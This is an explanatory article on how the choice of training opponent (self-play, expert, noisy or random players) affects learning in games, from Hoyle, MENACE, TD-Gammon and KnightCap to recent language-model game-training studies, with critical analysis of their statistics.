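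Training lengths are hard to compare across trainers because each learner stopped once it had played ten games in a row without losing to its own trainer. The lengths peak at 40% noise and then fall, although the learners from the noisier trainers were no better. Against a very poor trainer, Hoyle could meet the stopping rule before it had learned much. A learner that avoids defeat in 80% of its games has about an 11% chance of getting through the next ten without a loss, and it can keep playing until it does. The 58 games against a random player and the 36 against a perfect one therefore measure the time to reach different standards.

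Players rank differently on power than on reliability. In a separate match of 10,000 games, a perfect player beat the expert challenger in 16% of games and never lost. After training with 80% noise, Hoyle beat the same challenger in 41% of games but lost 32%. If a draw counts as half a win, Hoyle scored 54.5% and the perfect player 58%. The 16% is not an upper limit on power, although Epstein called it "maximal power". Her perfect player chose at random among safe moves and did not try to tempt its opponent into mistakes. A riskier player can win more often and still do worse overall.

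### Two lessons, then seven practice games

Neither perfect play nor noise was enough, so Epstein combined expert opposition with self-play. In *lesson-and-practice training*, Hoyle played two games against the perfect player and then seven against itself, repeating this cycle until it met the stopping rule. In the practice games, the Advisors favoured openings and moves that had worked before, so Hoyle tended to return to positions close to those in its lessons. It also made mistakes there and learned from them.

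She tried this method and the perfect trainer with two stopping rules, ten games in a row without a loss and 20.

| Training in lose tic-tac-toe | Games without a loss needed to stop | Average training games | Reliability against perfect player | Against expert | Against novice | Against random player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect trainer | 10 | 36 | 100% | 88% | 82% | 81% |
| Perfect trainer | 20 | 49 | 100% | 93% | 80% | 88% |
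| Lesson and practice | 10 | 123 | 95% | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Lesson and practice | 20 | 128 | 100% | 98% | 97% | 100% |

With the longer rule, lesson-and-practice training came close to making Hoyle reliable against everyone. Epstein (1993) notes in *Toward a Theory for Well-Guided Search* that it took more than three times as many games as the shorter training with the perfect player, but only about 28 of them were against that player, compared with about 36 when the perfect player was the only trainer. The method is therefore slower if all games count equally, but faster if games against an expert are scarce.

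The extra games do not seem to be the whole explanation. Epstein also gave the other trainers longer stopping rules, some requiring up to 100 games without a loss, but in most cases found no statistically significant improvement. The amount of stored information does not explain the difference either. With the shorter version of lesson-and-practice training, Hoyle stored about 323 items and was 95% reliable against the perfect challenger. With the 40% noise trainer, it stored about 326 items but was only 58% reliable. It mattered which positions Hoyle had learned about, and perhaps whose moves it had seen there.

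The comparison between the two versions of lesson-and-practice training is weaker. Epstein attributes the improvement to about one extra lesson. But a streak of 20 takes at least ten more games than a streak of ten, so continuing the same runs would have raised the average length by at least ten games. It rose by five, so the two rows must come from separate runs, and some of the gap between them may be luck. With only five runs per condition, one very bad run can lower an average by as much as 20 percentage points.

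This also affects the smaller differences between the noisy trainers. Reliability against the expert falls from 96% at 20% noise to 78% at 30%, then rises to 89% at 40%, which is hard to explain except by chance. Reliability against the perfect challenger is 100% with a perfect trainer and about 60% without one, and that gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

### A small board and a well-prepared learner

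Hoyle's design makes it hard to separate the effect of a trainer's strength from the effect of copying its moves. One Advisor recommended moves that an outside opponent had made in games it won or drew. A perfect trainer therefore gave Hoyle good moves to copy, while a noisy one sometimes gave it bad moves that it later had to unlearn. Epstein acknowledges that this slowed learning from the noisy trainers. In self-play, Hoyle had no outside opponent to copy. An agent that does not imitate its opponents might be harmed less by weak ones and helped less by perfect ones.

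MENACE does not imitate its opponents and has no built-in concept of three in a row, yet Brooks's results show some of the same pattern. The machine trained against a perfect player never lost to that player but was vulnerable to weaker ones, and the machine trained against a random player was helpless against a perfect one. Imitation therefore cannot be the only cause. Noise had a different effect, however, as MENACE played best overall after training against the player with 25% random moves, while noisy trainers did not make Hoyle more reliable overall in lose tic-tac-toe.

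That difference may come from the games or from the amount of practice. Brooks gave every machine 4,000 games, while Hoyle usually stopped after fewer than 100. Noise spreads a learner's experience over more positions, so the learner may need many more games to benefit from it. Hoyle's poor results with noisy trainers in lose tic-tac-toe could be partly due to training that ended too early, although stopping rules that allowed more training brought little improvement.

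A learner's existing knowledge can also determine whether it benefits from a strong trainer. Epstein later had Hoyle learn nine men's morris, a harder game played on 24 points, against a strong program written by hand. Hoyle lost every game at first. After she added two Advisors that used the lines drawn on the board, Hoyle lost 24 of 50 games, drew 17 and won nine. The first win came in game 27, and five of the nine came in the last eight games. The new Advisors did not store anything, so the gradual improvement suggests that they led Hoyle to positions from which the rest of the program could learn.

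Only 5,478 positions can occur in noughts and crosses, so a perfect trainer is easy to build, and a novice can reach a draw against it after a few dozen games. Larger games rarely offer either advantage. MENACE also learns about each position separately, whereas a neural network can apply what it has learned to similar positions, though it can still overfit to an opponent.

Random noise also makes a trainer weak in an unusual way. A trainer with 50% noise switches between perfect and arbitrary moves, while a mediocre human or an early checkpoint of a learning agent tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake. An opponent that repeats its mistakes might give the learner more practice at punishing common errors, but it might also teach habits that work only against those errors. Epstein's experiments varied only the frequency of the trainer's mistakes, not the kind.

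Epstein's results for self-play may also depend on the game. When two copies of Hoyle settled into safe play on a small board, nothing pushed them towards unfamiliar positions. She recommends widely varied training experience, and notes that some games provide this variety themselves. In backgammon, which TD-Gammon learned by self-play, the dice keep leading to new positions.

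## Does practice against an expert beat self-play?

TD-Gammon showed that a program could become strong without an expert to practise against. Researchers had largely given up on self-play by then, which Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, blame on problems of scale and the programs' weak or missing internal representations of the game. They add that self-trained programs usually developed odd strategies that failed against good players. In later backgammon experiments, learners that practised against an expert improved faster at first than those using self-play but did not end up clearly stronger. Similar comparisons in chess, Go and card games are harder to interpret, because the learners often differed in other ways besides their opponents.

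### TD-Gammon and its predecessor

Tesauro's earlier backgammon program, Neurogammon, learned from expert judgement. *Using Temporal Difference Learning to Train Players of Nondeterministic Board Games* (Matthews, 2006) describes a training set that included moves from experts' games and mistakes an expert had identified in games the half-trained program played against itself. Neurogammon won 59% of its games against Gammontool, a program from the computer company Sun.

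The first version of TD-Gammon, which Tesauro described in 1992, started from scratch and learned only from games against itself. Larger neural networks needed more practice. Pollack and Blair quote about 50,000 training games for a network with 10 hidden units (the units between its inputs and outputs), 100,000 for one with 20 and 200,000 for one with 40. TD-Gammon's best result was a 66% win rate against Gammontool, and it drew level with Neurogammon.

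This was a striking result for self-play, but it did not compare two kinds of opponent. Neurogammon used a different learning method and learned from individual moves that an expert had judged, not from the results of games against an expert. The test also made TD-Gammon look better than it was. Once the two sides' pieces had passed each other, Gammontool's own routine played out the rest of the game for both players, so TD-Gammon's poor play at this stage did not affect the results. The later versions that rivalled the best humans combined self-play with features Tesauro designed by hand, such as the chance that an opponent will hit an exposed piece, and searched further ahead.

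### Why backgammon suits self-play

Pollack and Blair wanted to know how much of TD-Gammon's success came from temporal-difference learning. They used a similar network, with 3,980 adjustable weights, but replaced the learning method with *hill-climbing*, a very simple method. In each round, their program made a copy of the network with small random changes and played it against the original. If the copy won at least three games out of four, the original's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. The researchers raised the required score as training went on.

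After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a fairly good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences and made public. The best networks from this method won about 45%. Pollack and Blair thought this was close to the level of the 1992 TD-Gammon, though Tesauro published a commentary disputing part of the comparison. Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped, but self-play and the nature of backgammon had mattered more.

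Backgammon has no draws, so two copies of a learner cannot settle into playing safely for one, and the dice add variety. The lead can also change hands late in the game. To measure this, the researchers took positions from their network's games against itself and played each one out with 200 different sequences of dice rolls. As long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning, p, mostly stayed between 15 and 85%. Even at 15%, the variance of the result, p(1 − p), is about half its maximum, so late moves can still affect the result and teach the learner something. In a game that an early blunder decides, the moves after it teach much less.

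They then replaced self-play with fixed opponents, using the networks they had saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 rounds. The current network and its altered copy each played the same opponent with the same dice, and the weights changed only if the current network lost all its games and the copy won all of its own. Learning against the weakest opponent was fast at first and slowed as wins became common. Against the strongest, it was very slow at first and sped up as the win rate rose towards 50%. Using the current network as the opponent produced better results than any of the three fixed opponents. Each result was averaged over four runs.

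This seems to confirm that learners improve fastest in even games, but the training rule partly guarantees that outcome. Suppose the network and its copy play one game each, both have a chance p of winning, and the two results are independent. The weights then change with probability p(1 − p), which is 25% for even games and about 1% when p is 0.01. (Sharing the dice makes the two results more alike, so the true figures are lower.)

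### Fast starts and similar finishes

*Learning to Play Board Games using Temporal Difference Methods* (Wiering, Patist and Mannen, 2005) compares three ways for a program to learn backgammon: playing against itself, playing against an expert program, and watching the expert play itself. The expert's games are good from the start, while a new learner's games against itself are close to random. But a learner that only watches never tries the moves it prefers, so it may go on overrating a move that experts avoid.

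The expert was a set of nine neural networks that had trained for more than a million games, and the learner was a set of three. According to Matthews, self-play and practice against the expert gave almost indistinguishable results, and watching was only slightly worse. After 200,000 games, the learner's best average score against the expert was 51%. A learner that has caught up with its expert gets roughly even games from either kind of practice, so the similar results are not surprising.

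Matthews studied learning curves in four dice games: backgammon; hypergammon, a simpler version with fewer pieces; pachisi, a traditional Indian race game for two teams of two; and Parcheesi, its American descendant, in which four players compete separately. The learners were small networks with ten hidden units, trained by temporal-difference learning for 100,000 games in backgammon and 50,000 in the other games. Matthews repeated each experiment five times and regularly tested the networks in 5,000 games against the program that also served as the skilled training opponent. This program was Pubeval for backgammon and hypergammon, and a simple set of hand-written rules for pachisi and Parcheesi.

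| Game | Score that means equal skill | Best score after self-play | After playing the skilled program | After playing random opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 50% | 48.6% | 48.1% | 7.3% |
| Hypergammon | 50% | 59.1% | 61.7% | 42.6% |
| Pachisi | 50% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Parcheesi | 25% | 35–38% | 35–38% | 27.1% |

In backgammon, training against a skilled opponent, Pubeval, gave networks a clear early lead over self-play. After 10,000 games, the networks trained against Pubeval won 39.2% of their test games on average, compared with 27.5% for self-play, a gap of about 90 rating points under the Elo formula. By the end of training, the gap had almost disappeared. Networks trained against a random opponent also learned quickly at first, but they improved very little after 10,000 games and levelled off far below the others.

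Hypergammon followed the same pattern, though random opponents did less damage there, probably because the simpler game requires less skill. In Parcheesi, self-play was the slowest method throughout. Watching two skilled players compete against two random ones was fastest at first, but after about 10,000 games, having two copies of the learner play one skilled and one random opponent narrowly overtook it. The pachisi scores were too erratic to compare learning speeds reliably. No pachisi learner came close to matching the performance of the hand-written rules, and Matthews suspects this was because of how the network represented the board.

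In backgammon, part of the early lead of the networks trained against Pubeval may have come from overfitting, because Pubeval was also the test opponent. The self-play networks faced Pubeval only in the tests and still caught up. Tests against a third program might have shown a smaller early gap, or put self-play ahead at the end.

### Learning from the other side's moves

These results seem to conflict with Pollack and Blair's. Their learner started very slowly against its strongest fixed opponent, while Matthews's learner started fastest against Pubeval. The strongest opponent in Pollack and Blair's experiment won only 40% of its games against Pubeval, so the difference cannot be that Pubeval was easier to beat.

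A more likely cause is that the two programs learned different things from a loss. The hill-climber used only game results. Matthews's program updated its estimates after every move by either player, so it could also learn from Pubeval's winning play.

Learning from the opponent's moves does not always help, though. *Reinforcement learning in the game of Othello* (van der Ree and Wiering, 2013) compared self-play with practice against a fixed opponent in that game, which has no dice. Which kind of practice worked better depended on the learning algorithm, but learning from both players' moves gave worse results than learning only from the learner's own.

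Algorithms differ in how they use another player's moves. Basic temporal-difference learning estimates how well a player will do if play continues as the learner has seen. The related *Q-learning* method estimates the value of each possible move, assuming the best available moves will follow, even if the player did not choose them. It can therefore learn about one policy while following another, as Wiering and colleagues explain.

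Copying an expert's view of a position can mislead a learner. Suppose an expert wins nine times in ten from a complicated attacking position. The learner may come to value such positions at 0.9, although it would win only four times in ten playing on its own. It would then steer towards positions it cannot yet handle. Self-play avoids this mismatch because the learner has to play on from the positions it reaches.

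### A chess program among human opponents

KnightCap learned chess from opponents whose strength rose with its own. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver (*KnightCap*, 1999) entered the program on the Free Internet Chess Server, where it played people and other programs. It searched many moves ahead, scored the positions at the end of each line and chose the move that led to the best outcome. At first, the scoring counted only the value of each piece, and a form of temporal-difference learning then adjusted it.

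The program had a rating of about 1650 after 25 games with learning switched off. With learning on, it reached 2150 in 308 games over three days, which its creators describe as the level of a human master. They repeated the experiment twice and got similar final ratings, although one run took nearly twice as many games, partly because the program had less memory.

Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver suggest in *Learning to Play Chess* that the server helped in two ways. Most people there prefer opponents of similar strength, so KnightCap met better players as its rating rose. These stronger opponents also led it into positions that it misjudged and that a good player could force it to enter. If KnightCap's evaluation of the game improved after a move it had not predicted, it ignored the improvement when learning, because the opponent might have blundered.

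The researchers then started again from the same piece values and had KnightCap play 600 games against itself, about twice as many as in the original run. This version scored only 11% in 100 games against the server-trained version, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. If the server-trained version was playing at 2150, a version still at 1650 should score about 5%, so KnightCap had learned rather little from self-play.

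The difference more likely came from the positions the two versions met than from the strength of their opponents, which was close to their own in both cases. Chess has no dice and KnightCap did not randomize its moves, so its games against itself were very similar to one another. They were also unlike games between people of the same level.

But 600 games is very little self-play compared with the 200,000 that TD-Gammon's largest early network needed. KnightCap's result shows only that self-play was a poor use of a few hundred games, and it might still have worked over a much longer run. Outside opponents were not enough for fast learning either. When the researchers set every value in the scoring system to that of a pawn, KnightCap began at about 1250 and gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 games on the same server. Like Epstein's Hoyle, KnightCap needed some knowledge of its own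 before it could learn quickly from better players.

### AlphaGo Zero and the effect of search

With far more computing power, self-play worked in Go, a game without dice. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from games between people and later beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Wiering (2018) reports in *Reinforcement learning* that its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from games against itself and beat AlphaGo. The human games gave AlphaGo expert moves to study rather than opponents to play, so this comparison is closer to the one between watching and playing in backgammon.

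AlphaGo Zero also learned from search. Before each move, it used its network to explore possible continuations, and training then adjusted the network to match the search's move choices more closely. A network with search usually plays better than the same network alone, so the network was in a sense learning from an expert stronger than itself, even though both sides of the board used the same network.

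In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) credits Monte Carlo tree search with a large jump in the strength of Go programs from 2006 onwards, before it was combined with neural networks. This method samples possible continuations instead of examining them all. AlphaGo used it too, but AlphaGo Zero made it central to training. The two programs also had different networks, so their match does not isolate the effect of leaving out human games.

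KnightCap provides a rare measurement of how search can affect learning. Its main version learned by comparing the positions that its search predicted. Baxter and colleagues also tried a version that chose its moves with the same kind of deep search but learned from the positions that actually occurred in the game. On the same server, this version gained 200 points in 300 games, compared with 500 points for the main version, and reached a lower peak.

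### Training against the examiner in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) tests whether the best preparation for an opponent is to practise against that opponent. In Big 2, a card game, four players each hold 13 cards, hidden from the others, and try to get rid of them first. Patwa trained agents for 320,000 games each and varied their three opponents.

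In current self-play, the latest version of the agent played all four hands. In checkpoint self-play, the opponents came from the current version and up to 20 saved ones. In the third condition, the agent played three copies of Smart, a hand-written program with fixed rules such as keeping pairs together and saving its twos, the highest cards. Patwa then tested each agent in 1,000 games against three copies of Smart, and another 1,000 each against three copies of Greedy, a simpler rule-based program, and three random players. A win rate of 25% means the agent is as good as its opponents.

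Patwa ran the comparison with two learning methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the probabilities of moves directly, while the Monte Carlo method estimates the value of each move from the final results of games.

| Method and training opponents | Against random players | Against Greedy | Against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current self-play | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
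| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo, current self-play | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo, checkpoints | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

Current self-play came first in every test, even against Smart. An agent that trains only against Smart should eventually find a best response to it, given enough practice and a good enough learning method. Patwa suggests that Smart's fixed rules kept leading the learner into the same small part of the game, so it explored too little. Training against older checkpoints may have wasted some practice on mistakes the learner could already exploit.

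The number of games was the same in both conditions, but current self-play produced roughly four times as many examples per game, because the agent learned from the decisions in all four seats. Against Smart, it learned only from its own seat. With PPO, the extra examples also meant more updates to the network. The Monte Carlo method made one update per batch of games regardless of the number of examples, and with it self-play led training against Smart by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 5.7 with PPO. The extra updates may therefore explain some of the lead, but the difference between the two methods is too small to be sure. A fairer test would give the agent that trains against Smart about four times as many games.

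Each result also comes from a single training run. A win rate near 40% over 1,000 test games has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and variation between training runs would add to that uncertainty. The gap between 43.5% and 40.6% could easily be noise. The larger gap, between 43.5% and 37.8%, is less likely to be noise, but repeated runs could still change it.

### Why the results disagree

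Dice explain part of the difference between backgammon and KnightCap's chess, but a learner can also vary its own play. In Big 2, Patwa gave the PPO agents a bonus for unpredictable moves. Without this bonus, current self-play reached only 37.1% against Smart, about the same as training against Smart with the bonus. Encouraging varied play therefore made about as much difference as changing the opponent. When self-play does worse in an experiment, the cause may be too little variety in the learner's moves rather than the choice of opponent.

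Which opponent works better can also depend on the learning algorithm. In Big 2, PPO did better training against checkpoints than against Smart, while the Monte Carlo method did slightly better against Smart, though a single run of each is weak evidence. The contrast was larger in backgammon, where a strong opponent held back a learner that used only game results but helped one that also learned from the opponent's moves.

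The answer also depends on when training stops and which resources are limited. In Matthews's backgammon experiment, training against the skilled opponent led by almost 12 percentage points after 10,000 games, but the choice of opponent hardly mattered after 100,000. If computing time is the limit, learning from recorded expert games may be the best option. Wiering and colleagues point out that a chess or draughts program may examine 1,000 positions to choose one move, so learning from a database of finished games could save 99.9% of the computation. That assumes the games already exist, and the expert in their backgammon experiment had itself needed more than a million training games.

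The choice of test opponent can favour one kind of training. In Epstein's small games, training against a perfect player looked best when the test opponent was also perfect, and much less impressive when it was not. Matthews and Patwa both tested their agents against the skilled opponent used in training, which should have favoured the agents that had practised against it. Self-play agents still roughly matched them in backgammon and beat them in Big 2, which is stronger evidence for self-play than the same scores against a neutral opponent would be. But neither study trained an adversary to look for weaknesses in the finished agents, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, so two agents with the same score against Pubeval or Smart could differ greatly in how exploitable they are.

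## Do language-model agents learn more from stronger opponents?

Unlike the learners in backgammon and Big 2, language models do not start from nothing, because their training text covers many games. Most experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they learn more from opponents near their own level than from much stronger ones. But these experiments mostly measure how well a model plays after a fixed amount of practice, not how quickly it improves, and several change more than the opponent's strength. In one experiment, the model that practised against an expert was the better player of that game but the worse player of most others.

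### One model, eight opponents

Zhang and colleagues compared the widest range of opponents. Their learner was Qwen2-7B, a small language model from Alibaba. It played each opponent 1,000 times at each of six games: noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Nim, Liar's Dice, Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards) and Breakthrough (a race to the far side of a board). The opponents were a player that moved at random, a copy of the model, and a tree-search player set to six strengths. The weakest setting tried at most 5 continuations before each move, and the strongest at most 1,000.

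Before training, the model won 56.59% of its games against the random player and about half against a copy of itself. Its win rate fell from 35.24% against the weakest search opponent to 5.40% against the strongest.

The researchers then trained a separate agent on the games against each opponent. For each move the model had made in a given position, they calculated how often the model went on to win. They labelled a move good if its win rate was above 0.5 and bad otherwise. They first trained the agent to imitate the good moves, then used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) to make good moves more likely and bad moves less likely.

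Each agent faced four test opponents: the random player, the strongest tree search, GPT-3.5, and a 2024 version of GPT-4. The self-play agent had the highest average win rate, and the results got worse as the training opponent got stronger.

| Test opponent | Win rate before training | Win rate after self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 52.44% | 70.15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.09% | 64.84% |
| GPT-4 | 28.40% | 54.76% |
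| Strongest tree search | 5.75% | 10.57% |
| Average | 32.17% | 50.08% |

Two of these test opponents were also training opponents, which should have helped the agents that practised against them, so the choice of tests does not explain self-play's lead. However, self-play helped the agent little against strong search. Most of the 10.57% comes from Kuhn poker, where luck matters a lot and the agent won 45% of its games. It lost every game of Connect Four and Nim.

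### Labels that favour even games

The 0.5 threshold itself puts strong opponents at a disadvantage. In self-play, the two sides' win rates average one half, so the threshold falls in the middle of the data. Against the strongest search, the model's win rate averaged 5.40%. If all games contributed the same number of moves, fewer than 11% of the moves could have had a win rate above 0.5, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 5.40%. A move that raised the model's chance of winning from 5% to 30% would be valuable, but this method would count it as bad.

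Draws add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues give two formulas, one that counts a draw as half a win and one that counts it as nothing. Under either, a move that always leads to a draw scores no higher than 0.5, so a model that defended flawlessly against a perfect noughts and crosses player would supply no moves to imitate. Setting the threshold at the model's average win rate against each opponent, much as Michie's later program did, would test strong opponents more fairly.

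A shortage of good moves also limits what the model learns from bad ones. KTO gave good and bad moves equal total weight by scaling down whichever kind was more common. If there were 100 good moves and 1,000 bad ones, each bad move would count a tenth as much as a good one.

This may partly explain why resampling did not help when training against a stronger opponent. Duplicating moves from games against the weakest search made the agent worse, and matching self-play's numbers of good and bad moves made it worse still. KTO already balanced the two kinds, so the copies mainly gave the model more practice on the same examples, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it overfitted. The copies also repeated any mistakes in the labels. Many positions late in a game of Connect Four would occur only once in 1,000 games, so a move's win rate there is just the result of that game, and a good move in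 a lost game counts as bad.

Self-play in this comparison also differed from the usual kind because the model played all its games before training began, so its opponent stayed at the starting level. The experiment therefore compared a fixed opponent of equal strength with weaker and stronger ones, and did not test whether it helps to have an opponent that improves with the learner. In a further experiment, the researchers repeated the process with new versions of the model playing older ones. The results improved at first, then fell slightly in the third round.

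The experiment does not measure learning speed either. Every agent had the same number of practice games, and the main comparison covers only how well each played afterwards. An agent trained against strong search might have needed more games, or it might have levelled off at a lower standard however long it practised.

### Fixed language models as opponents

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. The current version of the model played both sides, so its opponent improved during training. They compared each result with a running average for the same game and seat, because moving first is an advantage in some games. Without this adjustment, one model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on maths tests fell from 35% to 12%.

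The researchers mainly wanted to know whether games improve general reasoning. Self-play on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight maths, science and knowledge tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the average to 39.7%.

In another comparison, the learner's opponent was a random player or one of two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite. Training against the random player did not improve performance. Learners that faced the fixed language models improved at first, then levelled off with smaller gains than self-play produced.

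| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, when training against Gemini | Win rate against the version from 16 steps earlier, in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the learner was exploiting a fixed opponent and no longer really learning. But real improvement would also raise the win rate, and self-play gives scores near one half whether or not the agent improves, so these figures cannot settle the question. The smaller gains on tests outside the training games are better evidence for their interpretation.

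When the learner leveled off, the games were still close enough to be informative. At a win rate of 62.5%, p(1 − p) is 0.234, close to its maximum of 0.25, so one-sided games did not cause the plateau. A more likely cause is that Gemini kept playing in much the same way, so the learner met few new situations.

The 0% at step 16 probably understates the learner's true win rate. All three win rates against Gemini are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests a small number of test games. Before training, a model in the same study won 16 to 22% of its games against the larger Gemini-2.0-Flash, depending on the game. A learner that lost every game would also soon have had nothing to learn from, because each loss would match the running average.

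Low strength alone does not explain the random player's failure. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, random moves won 24.5% of noughts and crosses games and 31.3% of Kuhn poker games, while the untrained model won 17.5% and 21.5%. By that test, the random player was stronger than the untrained model in both games when training began. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, how the random player played seems to have mattered as well as how often it won.

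### An expert can help in the practised game

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared self-play with practice against a fixed expert. They trained Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses alone, then tested it on six games. Four were competitive, and the opponents in these were strong tree-search players or used game-theoretically optimal strategies. The other two were versions of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The scores are average returns, rescaled for each game, and higher is better.

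| Game | Self-play, moving first / second | Fixed expert, moving first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses (practised) | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 |
| Leduc hold'em (a larger poker game) | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 |

In noughts and crosses, practice against the expert gave better results than self-play, whether the agent moved first or second. The test opponent was also strong, so this practice may have resembled the test. In Connect Four and Hanabi, the self-play agent did better.

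Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents trained against experts overfit and fail to generalise, but the poker results are mixed. The expert-trained agent did worse when moving first and better when moving second. Averaged over the two seats, it was ahead in Kuhn poker and slightly behind in Leduc hold'em.

When the researchers trained agents on Kuhn poker, playing against an expert did not help even in Kuhn poker itself. The self-play agent scored 79.0 moving first and 22.5 moving second, while the agent trained against the expert scored 76.2 and 15.6. That agent also scored zero in all five other games. Yuan and colleagues call this a collapse of strategy, but zeros across such different games could also mean that the model no longer produced valid moves.

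A learner can learn little from an optimal opponent in games of bluff. If its opponent in rock-paper-scissors chooses each move equally often, the learner gets the same average result however it plays, so it cannot use the results to improve. Something similar happens in Kuhn poker, where an optimal player bluffs just often enough to make some of the learner's choices equally good.

A language model can still learn when its opponent is much stronger. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play noughts and crosses against a fixed larger model, Qwen3-14B. They used a form of GRPO, in which a model learns nothing from a group of games if it loses them all. Training raised the smallest model's success rate against the test opponent, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 1% to 75%. That model had 1.5 billion parameters. The success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from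 40% to 78%.

Only part of the smaller model's gain came from learning to play noughts and crosses. When Lyu and colleagues trained it only on matrix games, in which a player picks an action from a table of payoffs, its success rate at noughts and crosses rose to 34%. The same training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 40% to 23%. The smaller model may have learned to give valid answers, or some more general skill. A language model that starts with very poor results may therefore be closer to competent play than its win rate suggests, and a strong opponent may become useful to it sooner than to a learner that starts from scratch.

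### When the loser learns from the winner

A lopsided contest can be useful if the loser also trains on what the winner did. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, Hahn, Feng and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models answer the same instruction while other models in the pool scored the answers. In one version of the method, every model in the pool then trained to prefer the winning answer to the losing one, so a weak model could learn from a stronger one without ever beating it.

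Their matching rule reverses the usual advice to start with easy or equal opponents. Training begins by pairing models with the largest available gaps in reputation, a score that works like an Elo rating, and gradually moves to near-equal pairs. Hahn and colleagues reason that early mismatches give clear examples of better and worse answers, while close contests later teach finer distinctions. They found that matching by reputation improved the results. The task differs from a game, though, because judges can directly compare two answers to the same instruction, whereas a player's moves depend on what the opponent does.

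### A model that rewrites its program

A language-model agent can also improve at a game while the model's weights, the numbers that training would normally adjust, stay fixed. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AAArena, a benchmark in which an AI agent writes a program that plays a game, watches how the program does and rewrites it between matches. The opponents are 1,920 programs that people wrote for 12 games in a competition at Tsinghua University. The strongest AI agent, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 running in its Claude Code software, reached first place in six of the 12 games.

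Each AI agent could run 128 tests against individual opponents and study detailed replays. It could also enter its program against the whole pool 16 times, which gave it an Elo rating, a rank and the result against each opponent. Its final score was the highest rating any of its programs reached.

Yang and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to compare four ways of choosing opponents for the 128 tests. In the first, the AI agent chose its own opponents. In the second, it started against the 30th-ranked program and moved up the rankings, never returning to weaker ones. The third drew opponents at random, and the fourth used only the top four programs.

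| Game | Programs in pool | Own choice: Elo (rank) | Rising ladder: Elo (rank) | Methods from best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 2096.8 (4) | 2127.5 (3) | Ladder, own choice, random, top four |
| AntWar | 114 | 1180.5 (8) | 1311.7 (6) | Ladder, own choice, random, top four |
| Miracle | 253 | 1482.4 (20) | 1448.8 (24) | Own choice, random, ladder, top four |

Facing only the top four opponents gave the worst result in all three games. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated mismatches give the AI agent less useful information for improving its program. If so, the argument from p(1 − p) is only part of the explanation, because the agent could study every move of a lost game.

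The variety of opponents is another possible cause. The AI agent tested its program against four opponents at a time, so in the top-four condition it met the same four programs in each of 32 rounds. The final rating came from matches against the whole pool, and the agent had met most of that pool only in the 16 full entries. Separating strength from variety would require comparing the top four with four programs from the middle of the ranking.

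The comparison does not measure speed either, because every condition had the same budget. Yang and colleagues tripled the budget in four games in which the AI agent chose its own opponents. The agent's best program did not improve in two of these games, and rose from 26th to 19th and from 9th to 6th in the other two. They did not give the top-four condition a larger budget, so it is unclear whether those AI agents were learning slowly or could not improve further.

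### Replays, bare results and noise

In a separate experiment, the AI agent chose its own opponents and either received detailed replays or was told only whether it had won. In both conditions, it still got the usual information from its 16 entries against the whole pool.

| Game | Detailed replays: Elo (rank) | Bare results: Elo (rank) | Difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2236.1 (1) | 1710.1 (11) | 526 |
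| AntWar | 1118.7 (9) | 880.6 (22) | 238 |
| Miracle | 1528.2 (15) | 1461.1 (23) | 67 |

Replays should help because they show where a program went wrong. In the game Dorado, for example, GLM-5.3 corrected a program that still counted dead miners as occupying mines, an error that would not have been clear from the loss alone.

However, results vary widely even when the settings appear identical. Yang and colleagues report two sets of results in which GLM-5.3 chose its own opponents, tested four at a time and saw detailed replays. They report two more in which it also chose how many to test at once.

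| Game | Four opponents at a time | AI agent chooses the number |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 2096.8 and 2703.9 | 2281.6 and 2236.1 |
| AntWar | 1180.5 and 1208.7 | 1464.2 and 1118.7 |
| Miracle | 1482.4 and 1518.7 | 1436.8 and 1528.2 |

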